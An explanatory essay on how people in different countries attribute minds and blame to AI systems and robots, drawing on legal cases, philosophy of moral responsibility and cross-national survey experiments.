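# How Cultures Differ in Holding Machines Responsible, and What That Means for AI Rules

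## What it means to hold a machine responsible

People constantly hold one another responsible by working out who did what, whether that person could have known better, and whether to blame or punish anyone. Robots and AI systems now do many jobs that people used to do, and some of this work leads to harm. Psychologists study whom people blame in such cases, and philosophers ask whom they should blame. It also matters whether people in different countries judge alike, because a company may offer the same AI model in dozens of them.

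A small Canadian dispute shows how many separate judgments a single harm can call for. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares and got the answer that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline's policy excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets, applied, and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called that a remarkable submission, and awarded Moffatt $650.88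 in damages.

The chatbot helped cause the loss, since Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, and it doesn't imply fault, so even a storm can have it. Whether the chatbot was to blame is a question of moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an outcome. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples of causal responsibility without moral responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome before developing the capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one, has caused it but may not deserve blame.

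One can also ask whether the people involved were at fault, since Moffatt might have checked the airline's other pages and the airline might have checked its chatbot. Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm, is a separate question because it may exist without moral fault. In this case the airline was both at fault and liable. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had a mind, or whether anyone could wrong it by insulting it or switching it off.

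Denying that a machine can answer for itself also does not settle who pays. The Chinese news site Sixth Tone reported on a user surnamed Liang, who asked an AI system about a university in June 2025. The system made up a campus. When Liang produced proof of the error, it generated a promise of compensation and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court ruled that the AI had no "civil subject status", roughly the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name, and rejected the claim. The Canadian tribunal also would not treat the machine as a party in its own right, but Moffatt still received money.

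### Agency and experience

Mind perception is the attribution of a mind to something, whether or not it has one, and it involves more than one judgment. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had visitors to a website compare 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most of the surveys asked about a single mental capacity, so one respondent might repeatedly judge which of two characters could feel more pain. Across 2,399 completed surveys, the 18 capacities formed two clusters, each made up of capacities that tended to rise and fall together across the characters. Gray, Gray and Wegner called the first cluster experience, the capacity to feel, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and consciousness. They called the second agency, the capacity to plan, decide and control oneself,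 which included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents credited God with a great deal of agency and very little experience.

These dimensions seem to go with different moral roles. A moral agent can do right or wrong and answer for it. A being with moral standing has interests that count morally, so others can wrong it. Most adults are both, but a baby has only moral standing. Gray and her co-authors also asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a death. The answers correlated strongly with perceived agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and weakly with perceived experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlation was 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. This suggests that people who see a machine as able to plan but unable to feel will be more ready to blame it than to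 worry about hurting it.

This picture is rough. It rests on correlations across only thirteen characters, and morality was itself one of the capacities in the agency cluster, so part of the link between agency and moral agency comes from how agency was measured. Later ratings of real systems fit it only loosely. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports how 975 US residents rated 26 entities. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Among the AI systems, they gave the most agency to Cicero, a Meta program that plays the board game Diplomacy, but rated it fairly low on moral agency. A self-driving Tesla got the highest moral agency rating among the AI systems, about level with a chimpanzee. Respondents may have been rating how much harm a system could do as well as its mind, since a car can kill someone and a board-game program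 cannot.

### What moral responsibility requires

None of this shows that a machine really is a fitting target of blame. Philosophers usually require several conditions for that, one of which is control. If a driver has her car checked and drives carefully, but a wheel comes off, she is not to blame for the damage. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) uses this case to illustrate what it calls the Control Principle. According to an earlier version of the Stanford entry, Aristotle paired control with knowledge, so the action must originate in the agent and she must be aware of what she is doing. Many philosophers today also require responsiveness to reasons, the ability to recognise considerations for and against an action and to act accordingly. Someone who injures a bystander during an epileptic seizure is not exercising this ability.

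Most philosophers think that current machines do not meet the conditions for responsibility, and Kneer and Christen speak of a broad consensus. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues this for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. On this account, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own, which requires states that mean something to the agent. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake by the thermometer. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. They compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then draw one using those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, but Keshet does not count this random variation as choice. Keshet extends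 the argument to models that generate reasoning steps before answering, because the same mechanism produces those steps.

Describing a model's mechanism without mentioning reasons does not show that the model lacks them, because a description of neurons firing would not mention reasons either. Keshet accepts that meaningful states may have a physical basis, so something else has to separate the model from the brain. Keshet proposes grounding, arguing that a model trained on text connects words only with other words, and that models that also process images or sound still rely heavily on text. That is partly an empirical claim about particular systems, and better ones could weaken it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more modest doubt about competence. It points out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and lacks a stable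 standpoint of its own, which counts against robust moral competence whatever one thinks about machine consciousness.

Not everyone rules out moral agency in machines. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp, which holds that a sufficiently complex system could in principle be a moral agent because it reasons, interacts and makes normative judgments. Sceptics reply that such a system would still lack consciousness or moral understanding, or would only act in accordance with reasons, not for them. *Against Coercion* (2026) defends a bolder position, that weak responsiveness to reasons is enough and that current language models arguably show some already. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, leave the question open. They object to disqualifying machines for "being programmed" when biology and upbringing shape human behaviour too, and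 they add that nobody has direct access to another mind, human or artificial.

Whether a machine can be responsible depends largely on what counts as responding to a reason. If it only has to change its behaviour appropriately when the reasons change, then a chatbot that corrects its fare advice after a customer pastes in the policy shows at least some of the capacity that responsibility requires. Better behaviour would not establish that capacity if the reasons must also matter to the chatbot.

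An older tradition requires even less for responsibility. In 1930 the philosopher Moritz Schlick argued that the responsible party is whoever punishment and reward can usefully influence. A system that its developers retrain after complaints seems to fit that description uncomfortably well. The usual objection, which the Stanford entry credits to R. Jay Wallace, is that blame is directed at whoever did the wrong, while accounts like Schlick's include anyone it would be useful to influence.

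### The responsibility gap

If the majority is right that a machine cannot answer for the harm, the natural next step is to look for a human who can. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that sometimes there is none. One of his examples is an office lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagined an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who should be tried for the crime.

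Kneer and Christen put the shared argument in a form close to this:

- **Premise 1.** Autonomous systems that learn cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do.
- **Premise 2.** In some situations no human, whether programmer, user or owner, can justly bear it either.
- **Conclusion.** Such systems can do harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. This is a responsibility gap.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that to hold someone responsible is to treat them as a proper object of punishment, that punishment must make its target suffer, and that it is hard to imagine a machine suffering. This makes experience a condition of responsibility, whereas the respondents in the study by Gray and her co-authors tied deserved punishment mainly to agency. Sparrow accepts the odd consequence that a machine able to suffer in the required way would be a full moral person, so an army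 that sent it into battle to spare human soldiers would gain nothing morally.

To support the second premise, Sparrow considers each human who might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the system's limits, and they could not foresee everything it would learn, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepts a risk in deploying the weapon, as with artillery that may land off target, but the weapon, unlike a shell, selects its own target. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to answer for what they do.

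Sceptics mostly attack this second premise. Sven Nyholm, whose view Kneer and Christen discuss, argues that supervisors can be responsible for harm done by those under them, and that this carries over to machines. Even Matthias conceded that the lift's maker might be at fault for selling it without a proper warning. Plenty of harm done through machines involves no gap. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada was to blame because it had failed to take reasonable care. A gap opens only when everyone involved took due care and harm still occurred. People may then want somebody punished though nobody is to blame, a mismatch that the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap.

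### Comparing judgments across countries

Researchers can test whether ordinary people reason like Sparrow if they ask about norms and blame separately. A norm judgment, made before an agent acts, concerns what the agent may or should do, while a blame judgment concerns how much fault it bears for what it did. Someone could think that a chatbot and a human clerk should meet the same standard of accuracy and still blame the clerk more for the same wrong answer.

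Calling an act wrong is also different from blaming whoever did it. Stuart and Kneer (2021) note in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that a person in a moral dilemma may act wrongly whatever they do and deserve no blame for it. In their experiment, 513 people in the United States read about "Jarvis", who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version. How wrong participants called the act depended heavily on whether Jarvis knew about the side effect, but did not differ significantly between the three types of agent. These ratings don't show how much participants blamed each agent.

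A cross-national experiment repeats such a design in several countries. Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's scenario into a short story and gave it to people in the United States, Japan and Germany in their native languages. In the story, a General Smith sends out an aircraft, and its pilot bombs the surrendering soldiers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about either an experienced human pilot called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths, with separate questions for causal and moral responsibility. Because assignment was random, the researchers can attribute a reliable difference between the two versions to the type of pilot. They have no such assurance about the cause of differences between countries, since they cannot randomly assign people to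 countries.

Differences between countries come in two forms, which the following invented figures for average blame illustrate.

| | Human agent | Robot agent | Human minus robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Country B | 6.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Country C | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

A and B differ in level. People in B blame both the human and the robot one point more than people in A do, but the human gets one point more than the robot in both countries. A and C differ in pattern. Their averages are both 4.5, but people in A blame the human more and people in C blame the robot more. The pattern would also differ if people in both countries blamed the human more, but by a larger margin in one. Researchers who asked only about robots would find B and C identical and miss that people in C, unlike those in B, blame the robot more than the human. A difference in level may have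 little to do with machines, since it can arise from how a word was translated or from local habits in using rating scales.

Statisticians call a difference in level a "main effect" of country, and a difference in pattern an "interaction" between country and type of agent. Kneer and Christen found that people in the three countries differed very slightly in how wrong they called the bombing (main effect, p = 0.022), but found no significant difference between countries in how much it mattered whether a human or a machine was flying (interaction, p = 0.44). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference. Each of the six groups had only about fifty people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in pattern.

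Most studies of this kind use country of residence as a stand-in for culture. Kneer and Christen recruited participants through one online work platform per country, kept only native speakers, and described the comparison as cross-cultural. But countries also differ in language, law, religion, wealth and much else, and people within a country do not all share one outlook. Such an experiment directly measures differences between samples of online workers, and attributing those differences to culture requires further evidence.

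## Whether people in different countries see minds in machines

The survey by Gray and her co-authors linked blaming something to seeing agency in it, and worrying about harming it to seeing experience in it. If those links hold elsewhere, people in different countries who see different minds in the same machine may also judge it differently. The usual guess is that the main difference is between East and West. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites three studies from 2017 and 2018 that suggest people in countries such as China and Japan attribute minds to machines more readily than people in the United States, Germany or Italy.

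Larger surveys have since covered far more of the world, and they give that line little support. Countries differ, sometimes by a lot, but their ranking depends on the question. People may call a chatbot humanlike without thinking it feels anything, and they may accept an AI doctor without thinking it has a mind.

### The same chatbot in ten countries

The most direct comparison comes from Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. In the first of two studies, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting in their own language about everyday subjects, such as food, with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human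 or to have a body or emotions.

Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on ten attributes, and the researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as anthropomorphising. By that standard, almost 68% found it humanlike, 90% intelligent, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious. Men and women did not differ significantly in how humanlike they found it, and neither did heavy and light users of AI.

The average humanlike rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Both averages are above the neutral midpoint of 3. The gap of 0.69 is a little over half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average, so many people in the second group of countries gave higher ratings than many people in the first.

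The two groups do not match the division between East and West, since Japan and South Korea are in the same group as the United States and Germany. The researchers noticed these groups in the data and had not predicted them. Each country's cultural distance from the United States correlated with the humanlike ratings at 0.52, but with only ten countries a correlation of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.127). The study did not include China because people there could not access the OpenAI model.

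Nobody rated a human conversation partner, so the group that gave the chatbot higher ratings may simply be more willing to give anything a high rating. The comparison also uses a single rating of how humanlike the chatbot seemed, which combines agency with experience. A Nigerian who gives the chatbot a 5 might be impressed by its reasoning or by its warmth, and on Gray's account only its reasoning should much affect how much people blame it.

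### What people mean when they call a chatbot conscious

Three quarters of the participants called the chatbot conscious after discussing dinner with it, but their own words suggest a more ordinary impression. After the chat, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked whether anything specific had made participants feel that they were, or were not, talking to a human. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22.5% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5%, or at most five people, mentioned consciousness.

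Part of the explanation may be that the rating scale itself suggested the idea of consciousness. Someone who would never have thought of consciousness still has to pick a number, and "conscious" can mean as little as "keeping track of what I typed". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) adds that a person can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it, although researchers often treat such answers as reports of belief. A follow-up experiment by Schimmelpfennig's team fits this explanation, because a more humanlike design raised the humanlike ratings without significantly changing the consciousness ratings.

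However, the open answers are limited evidence of whether people believe the chatbot is conscious, because the question asked what had made it seem human, which invites them to name cues. Someone who thought it was conscious might answer that it replied quickly and understood them, because those signs had persuaded them. The coding was also rough. Two researchers who sorted a sample of answers into 38 categories agreed only modestly (0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and an AI model then coded the full set. The answers therefore show that consciousness is not the first thing people mention, but they do not establish how many people believe the chatbot is conscious.

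A more direct question produces a much lower figure. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17% of respondents in nationally representative US surveys think some current AIs are sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT. More Americans attributed emotions and feelings to AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the number had fallen back to its 2021 level. The 17% and the 75% are not strictly comparable, because the higher figure pools ten countries and the United States belongs to the group that found the chatbot less humanlike. Still, nationality is unlikely to explain most of a gap that size. Americans in the study by Ladak and his co-authors rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, which is also more consistent with the lower figure.

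The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, has asked about consciousness in far more countries. It reports that 36.3% of the global public have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This figure combines two different experiences, and people often feel understood by a well-written reply without believing that the machine has a mind. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, lists some of the experiences that participants described. One was that the AI gave the feedback the person expected, and another was "By selecting what tasks I need", which a to-do list app could also do.

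The most striking regional difference in the CIP data is in agreement with a sceptical statement: that the speaker will always see AI as a well-oiled machine and does not believe it is conscious. In Arabic-speaking regions, 93–100% agreed, compared with 19–22% in Southern Europe. Taken at face value, that is a far larger divide than any in the ten-country study. Egyptians were among those in that study who found the chatbot most humanlike. The two results can both be true, despite the apparent conflict, because an Egyptian may find that a chatbot talks very much like a person and still be quite sure that it is not conscious.

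The existence of the gap is more certain than its size. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. That averages roughly a dozen people per country in each round. Regional figures pool several countries, but a share of 100% still suggests a small group. The statement also combines two claims, so a Spaniard could reject the comparison with a well-oiled machine without thinking that AI is conscious.

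### Friendship with a chatbot

Other researchers have studied companionship, reasoning that people who see a mind in a chatbot should find it better company. Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine published two such studies in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* in 2025. In the first, 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent, said how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, with a stranger and with a chatbot.

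Both groups preferred the friend to the chatbot, the European-heritage students by 2.85 standard deviations and the East Asian students by 1.60. They also preferred the stranger to the chatbot, but by only 0.99 and 0.23 standard deviations respectively. East Asian students born outside Canada looked forward to the chatbot slightly more than those born there, as one would expect if growing up in Canada made people less keen on chatbots.

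Across the two studies, East Asian participants generally expected to enjoy chatbots more than Western participants did, and friends and strangers less. This is harder to dismiss than higher ratings for all three would be, because a general habit of giving high ratings would have raised the scores for friends and strangers too.

The second study compared 360 adults in the United States, 314 in China and 310 in Japan, each answering in their own language. Chinese participants expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than one with a stranger, while Americans put the chatbot last. Folk and his co-authors also showed everyone the same text exchange, telling some people that "Participant A" was talking to a chatbot and others that the partner was a person. They said that Participant A felt very emotionally connected afterward and could imagine a lasting friendship. Americans approved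 of this considerably less when the partner was a chatbot (by 0.60 standard deviations), while Chinese participants' approval did not differ significantly between the two cases.

Unlike Chinese participants, Japanese participants marked the chatbot friendship down about as much as Americans did, with no significant difference in the size of the reduction (p = 0.367). They also found the exchange more unnerving than Americans did, whoever the partner was. Merging the Chinese and Japanese samples into one "East Asian" group would have hidden the difference between them.

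The study measured anthropomorphism directly, with an eight-question scale about technology. Chinese participants scored highest, then Japanese, then Americans. These scores statistically accounted for part of the difference in how much people expected to enjoy a chatbot, even after Folk and his co-authors controlled for exposure to advanced technology. But participants answered everything in one sitting, so liking the idea of talking to chatbots could instead lead people to see them as more human. Across the two studies, participants either predicted their own enjoyment or judged someone else's, and none of them talked to a chatbot.

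### Traits, jobs and fear

How much a machine's apparent mind matters to people might depend mostly on the machine's job. Sincerity, for example, may matter a great deal in a priest but not in a satnav. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, built a model on this idea and tested it on 10,000 people, 500 in each country. The study covered six jobs: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist.

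The survey had three stages:

1. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good holder of each job should be.
2. They watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have the same eight traits.
3. They rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job, again from 0 to 100.

For each person and job, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's potential equalled or exceeded the requirement. This count, the match, runs from 0 to 8. The model predicts that fear falls as the match rises. The table shows the calculation for the job of doctor, using invented ratings from two imaginary people in different countries.

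| Trait | Ana: doctor needs | Ana: AI could have | Ben: doctor needs | Ben: AI could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80 | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Sincere | 90 | 50 | 85 | 60 |
| Tolerant | 75 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Fair | 85 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Competent | 95 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Determined | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| Intelligent | 90 | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| Imaginative | 50 | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| **Match** | | **2** | | **6** |

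Ana thinks AI could be determined and intelligent enough to be a doctor but would fall short on every other trait. Ben demands less of doctors and expects more of AI, so for him it falls short only on sincerity and fairness. Fear was about one point lower for each additional matched trait, so the model predicts that Ben will be about four points less afraid than Ana, other things being equal. The count is crude because Ana's narrow shortfall on imagination counts the same as her 40-point shortfall on warmth.

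Four points is small compared with the differences between countries. Average fear exceeded 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and was below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. Even a person with a match of 8 would have predicted fear only about eight points lower than a person with a match of 0, which is less than the gap between the two groups of countries. Among individuals, the match explained 0.4% of the variation in fear.

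The model did far better with averages. When Dong and colleagues gave each country one average match and one average fear score per job, the match explained 40% of the variation. Some of the improvement comes from averaging over 500 people, which removes most of the individual noise. Some also comes from differences between the jobs, and when the researchers gave each job its own baseline level of fear, the figure dropped to about 15%. The model also gives each country its own baseline, so it is better suited to comparing jobs within a country (why people fear AI judges more than AI journalists) than to comparing countries (why Indians are more afraid overall than Japanese people).

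Even so, the differences between countries are too large to come from chance differences between individuals. To check this, the researchers pooled all the answers and randomly drew 20 artificial "countries" of 500 answers each. The real countries varied far more than the artificial ones on every measure. For fear, the standard deviation was roughly 4 to 6 points between real countries, depending on the job, and 1 to 2 points between artificial ones. Real countries differed more in how they rated AI's potential to have particular traits, with a standard deviation of about 6 to 11 points depending on the trait.

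The order of the jobs varied much less from country to country. AI judges came first or second for fear in all 20 countries, and AI journalists came last or second to last in 17. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that people can decide for themselves what to do with a news story but have little say over a court's verdict. The model underestimated fear of AI judges almost everywhere, so missing traits don't seem to explain all of that fear, and having little say could be part of the reason.

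The most useful result for mind perception may be that ratings of AI's potential did not predict fear on their own, either among individuals (p = 0.115) or among country averages (p = 0.936). A country's level of fear is therefore poor evidence of whether its people see a warm or intelligent mind in AI. China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries, also did not show the expected link between trait matching and fear. Dong and her co-authors don't make much of this, since a few exceptions among 20 countries are to be expected, but they suggest that trait matching may matter less where people have little fear to begin with.

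Fear also depends on what researchers ask people to imagine. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern, but worry was high in Western countries. In the job survey, people in India and Saudi Arabia were as fearful as people in the United States. Someone can be hopeful about AI in general and still not want it to decide a court case.

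### Handing over a role

Willingness to let AI take on a role is an even less direct measure of whether people see minds in machines, but it shows how much countries can differ for reasons that have little to do with minds. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 30,994 internet users in 35 countries gave in 2023. The table shows the percentage who somewhat or strongly agreed that they would use AI in each role.

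| Role for AI | Average of 35 countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion, supporting the person in daily tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot for a minor mental health challenge | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher for the person's child | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| Doctor who diagnoses the person | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Yankouskaya and her co-authors describe this order as a robust hierarchy, with companionship at the top. The wording may have helped produce it by leading people to rank the roles by what could go wrong. The companion would help with day-to-day tasks, which sounds more like an assistant than a friend, and the mental health challenge was explicitly minor, whereas the doctor would make the diagnosis.

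Trust in online information was the strongest predictor. People with high trust (one standard deviation above average) had a 54.5% predicted chance of accepting an AI doctor, compared with 30.4% for people with low trust (one standard deviation below). Loneliness hardly mattered, even for the AI companion, where it shifted the predicted chance by 0.2 percentage points. This is a little surprising because *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites evidence that lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphise. If they do anthropomorphise AI more, it did not make them noticeably more willing to accept an AI companion.

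Trust, optimism, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction and gender together accounted for about 28% of the variation between countries. After adjusting for these factors, Yankouskaya and colleagues still found a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the most and least willing countries. Mind perception might explain part of the remaining difference, but the survey did not cover it. The survey also did not cover health care, and a person who can't get an appointment with a human doctor may well accept an AI one without having any view about its mind.

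### Why Japan comes out both high and low

Japan is the standard example of a country at ease with humanlike machines, and its results are the hardest to put together.

| What people judged | How Japan came out | Study |
|---|---|---|
| How humanlike a chatbot seemed after a short conversation | In the lower group, with the United States, Germany and South Korea | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues |
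| How far technology has human characteristics | Above the United States, below China | Folk and co-authors |
| Somebody's friendship with a chatbot rather than a person | Marked down about as much as in the United States | Folk and co-authors |
| Fear of AI in six jobs | Among the lowest of 20 countries | Dong and colleagues |

The findings conflict partly because the studies compared different countries. Folk and his co-authors compared Japan only with the United States and China. In the ten-country study, Japan and the United States fell into the same group, below six countries that Folk's study did not include. So Japanese people could anthropomorphise somewhat more than Americans but less than Nigerians or Brazilians. On this reading, the older studies were not wrong about Japan and the West, but they compared too few countries to show that most of the variation might lie elsewhere.

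Participants in the two studies also judged different things. Folk's participants answered general questions about technology, which people can answer from an idea of what robots are or might become. Schimmelpfennig's participants had just spent four minutes with a particular chatbot whose instructions were written in English. Someone open to the idea of a machine with a mind may for that reason be more critical of a clumsy one. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second study, some humanlike design features lowered Japanese participants' trust. The researchers offer a similar explanation, suggesting that familiarity with humanlike machines may raise expectations and make people quicker to notice what is inauthentic. They did not test this explanation, and the result is based on only about 100 Japanese participants per version of the chatbot.

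Japan's low fear can't be compared directly with the other results. Since perceived potential did not predict fear in Dong's data, a Japanese respondent could be unafraid of an AI care worker because it seems kind or because it seems like a useful appliance. People with these different reasons would probably disagree about whether the care worker deserves any blame when it drops a patient.

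## Whether people blame the machine itself

Researchers usually test whether people blame a machine by describing one that did something arguably wrong and asking how much blame it deserves. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) did this in Japan and the United States in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, using a story about a runaway train in a coal mine. They concluded that people in the two countries differ in how readily they accept that a robot can be blamed, but that people in both countries blame a robot more than a human for standing by while people die.

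### The runaway mine train

The story is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which somebody can save several people only by causing one person's death. In the main experiment, a train has lost its brakes and is about to kill four miners. A repairman can stop it by opening a chute and dropping a load of coal onto the track, but a miner working there would fall through and die. Other participants read the same story with an advanced repair robot in place of the repairman.

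The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions, in which either a human repairman or a robot either opened the chute or left it shut. Participants first said whether opening the chute was morally permissible, which is a norm judgment. They then learned what the repairman or robot had decided, and rated blame on a slider from "No blame at all" to "The most blame possible". They explained each answer in writing.

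Komatsu and his co-authors expected culture to affect some of these answers more than others:

- **Disqualification.** Japanese participants would less often refuse to treat the robot as a proper target of moral judgment, because many writers describe Japan as a country that sees robots as humanlike helpers.
- **Norms.** Japanese participants would permit the robot to sacrifice the miner more readily than the repairman, while Americans would treat the two alike. Earlier research had found people in Japan somewhat more reluctant to sacrifice one person for several, and had put this down to relationships there being more stable and harder to replace. A robot has no such relationships.
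- **Blame.** People in both countries would blame the robot more than the repairman for leaving the chute shut, as earlier US studies had found. Blaming involves working out causes, intentions and reasons, which people seem to do in much the same way everywhere.

Disqualifying a robot from blame is different from blaming it only a little. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* describes a similar stance that the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude, in which you deal with somebody without holding them answerable. The paper quotes his remark that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". A dead miner's family might likewise want the robot scrapped without resenting it. Komatsu's team searched the written explanations for this stance by keyword and checked the results by hand. They counted, for example, people who wrote that it was just a robot or who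 blamed its designers instead.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualified the robot | 18.7% | 25.1% |
| Would permit the robot to open the chute | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Would permit the repairman to open the chute | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Mean blame across all versions | 26.6 | 36.5 |
| Extra blame for a robot that did nothing, in standard deviations | 0.42 | 0.24 (not significant) |

As predicted, fewer Japanese participants disqualified the robot (p = 0.04). Almost all of the difference came from people's explanations of their blame ratings. When they explained what was permissible, only 4.6% in each country disqualified the robot. That makes sense, because a machine needs fewer capacities to follow a rule than to deserve blame for breaking one.

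The evidence on norms is less settled. Only Japanese participants were more willing to permit action by the robot than by the human, but the difference between the countries was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). In an earlier experiment, 503 Japanese adults read an easier version of the dilemma, in which the agent could switch the train onto a side track. They also favoured the robot, by about ten percentage points, but so did Americans in an older study, by about eight. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that harder dilemmas reveal cultural norms more clearly. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

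Across both countries, participants blamed the robot and the repairman about equally for opening the chute (42.4 and 41.2), but they blamed the robot more for leaving it shut (23.7 and 14.3). The researchers think people may excuse the repairman's inaction more readily because they can imagine why a person would shrink from killing a miner, but can't as easily imagine a robot's reasons.

These results do not fit well with the idea that people blame something more when they think it has more agency. Japanese participants rated robots higher than Americans did on agency (7.28 against 5.96 out of 10) and experience (3.45 against 2.17), but they blamed both humans and robots less overall. These ratings also did not explain why fewer Japanese participants disqualified the robot. Answers to the agency questions were not very consistent with one another, so this is weak evidence against a link,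 but it does not support the idea that a country's view of robot minds predicts how much its people blame robots.

### How parallel the blame is

Komatsu and his co-authors call the pattern of blame parallel because the extra blame for an inactive robot did not differ significantly between Japan and the US. But the American result was not significant on its own. They point out that the US sample was smaller and that an earlier US study using the same story found an effect of 0.43, almost exactly the Japanese figure.

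Their best evidence comes from roughly 250 people who said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had left it shut. In both countries, these people gave the robot just under 17 points more blame than the repairman. The researchers reason that doing nothing broke a norm for this group. That goes a little too far, since people can think an act is permissible without thinking it is a duty, but the similarity between the countries is still striking.

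A bigger problem is that the analysis left out everyone who had disqualified the robot, so the parallel holds only among people willing to judge it. The following illustration combines the real disqualification rates with invented blame scores.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accept the robot as a target of blame | 81.3% | 74.9% |
| Their mean blame (invented) | 30 | 30 |
| Blame from everyone else (assumed) | 0 | 0 |
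| **Mean blame across all participants** | **24.4** | **22.5** |

Among people who accepted the robot as a target of blame, the average blame was the same in each country. Counting those who disqualified the robot as giving it zero blame produces a gap of two points across the whole sample. That gap is small, and zero may be too low, because these people had already moved the slider and some may have chosen a higher number. So the exclusions probably did not hide a large difference between the countries.

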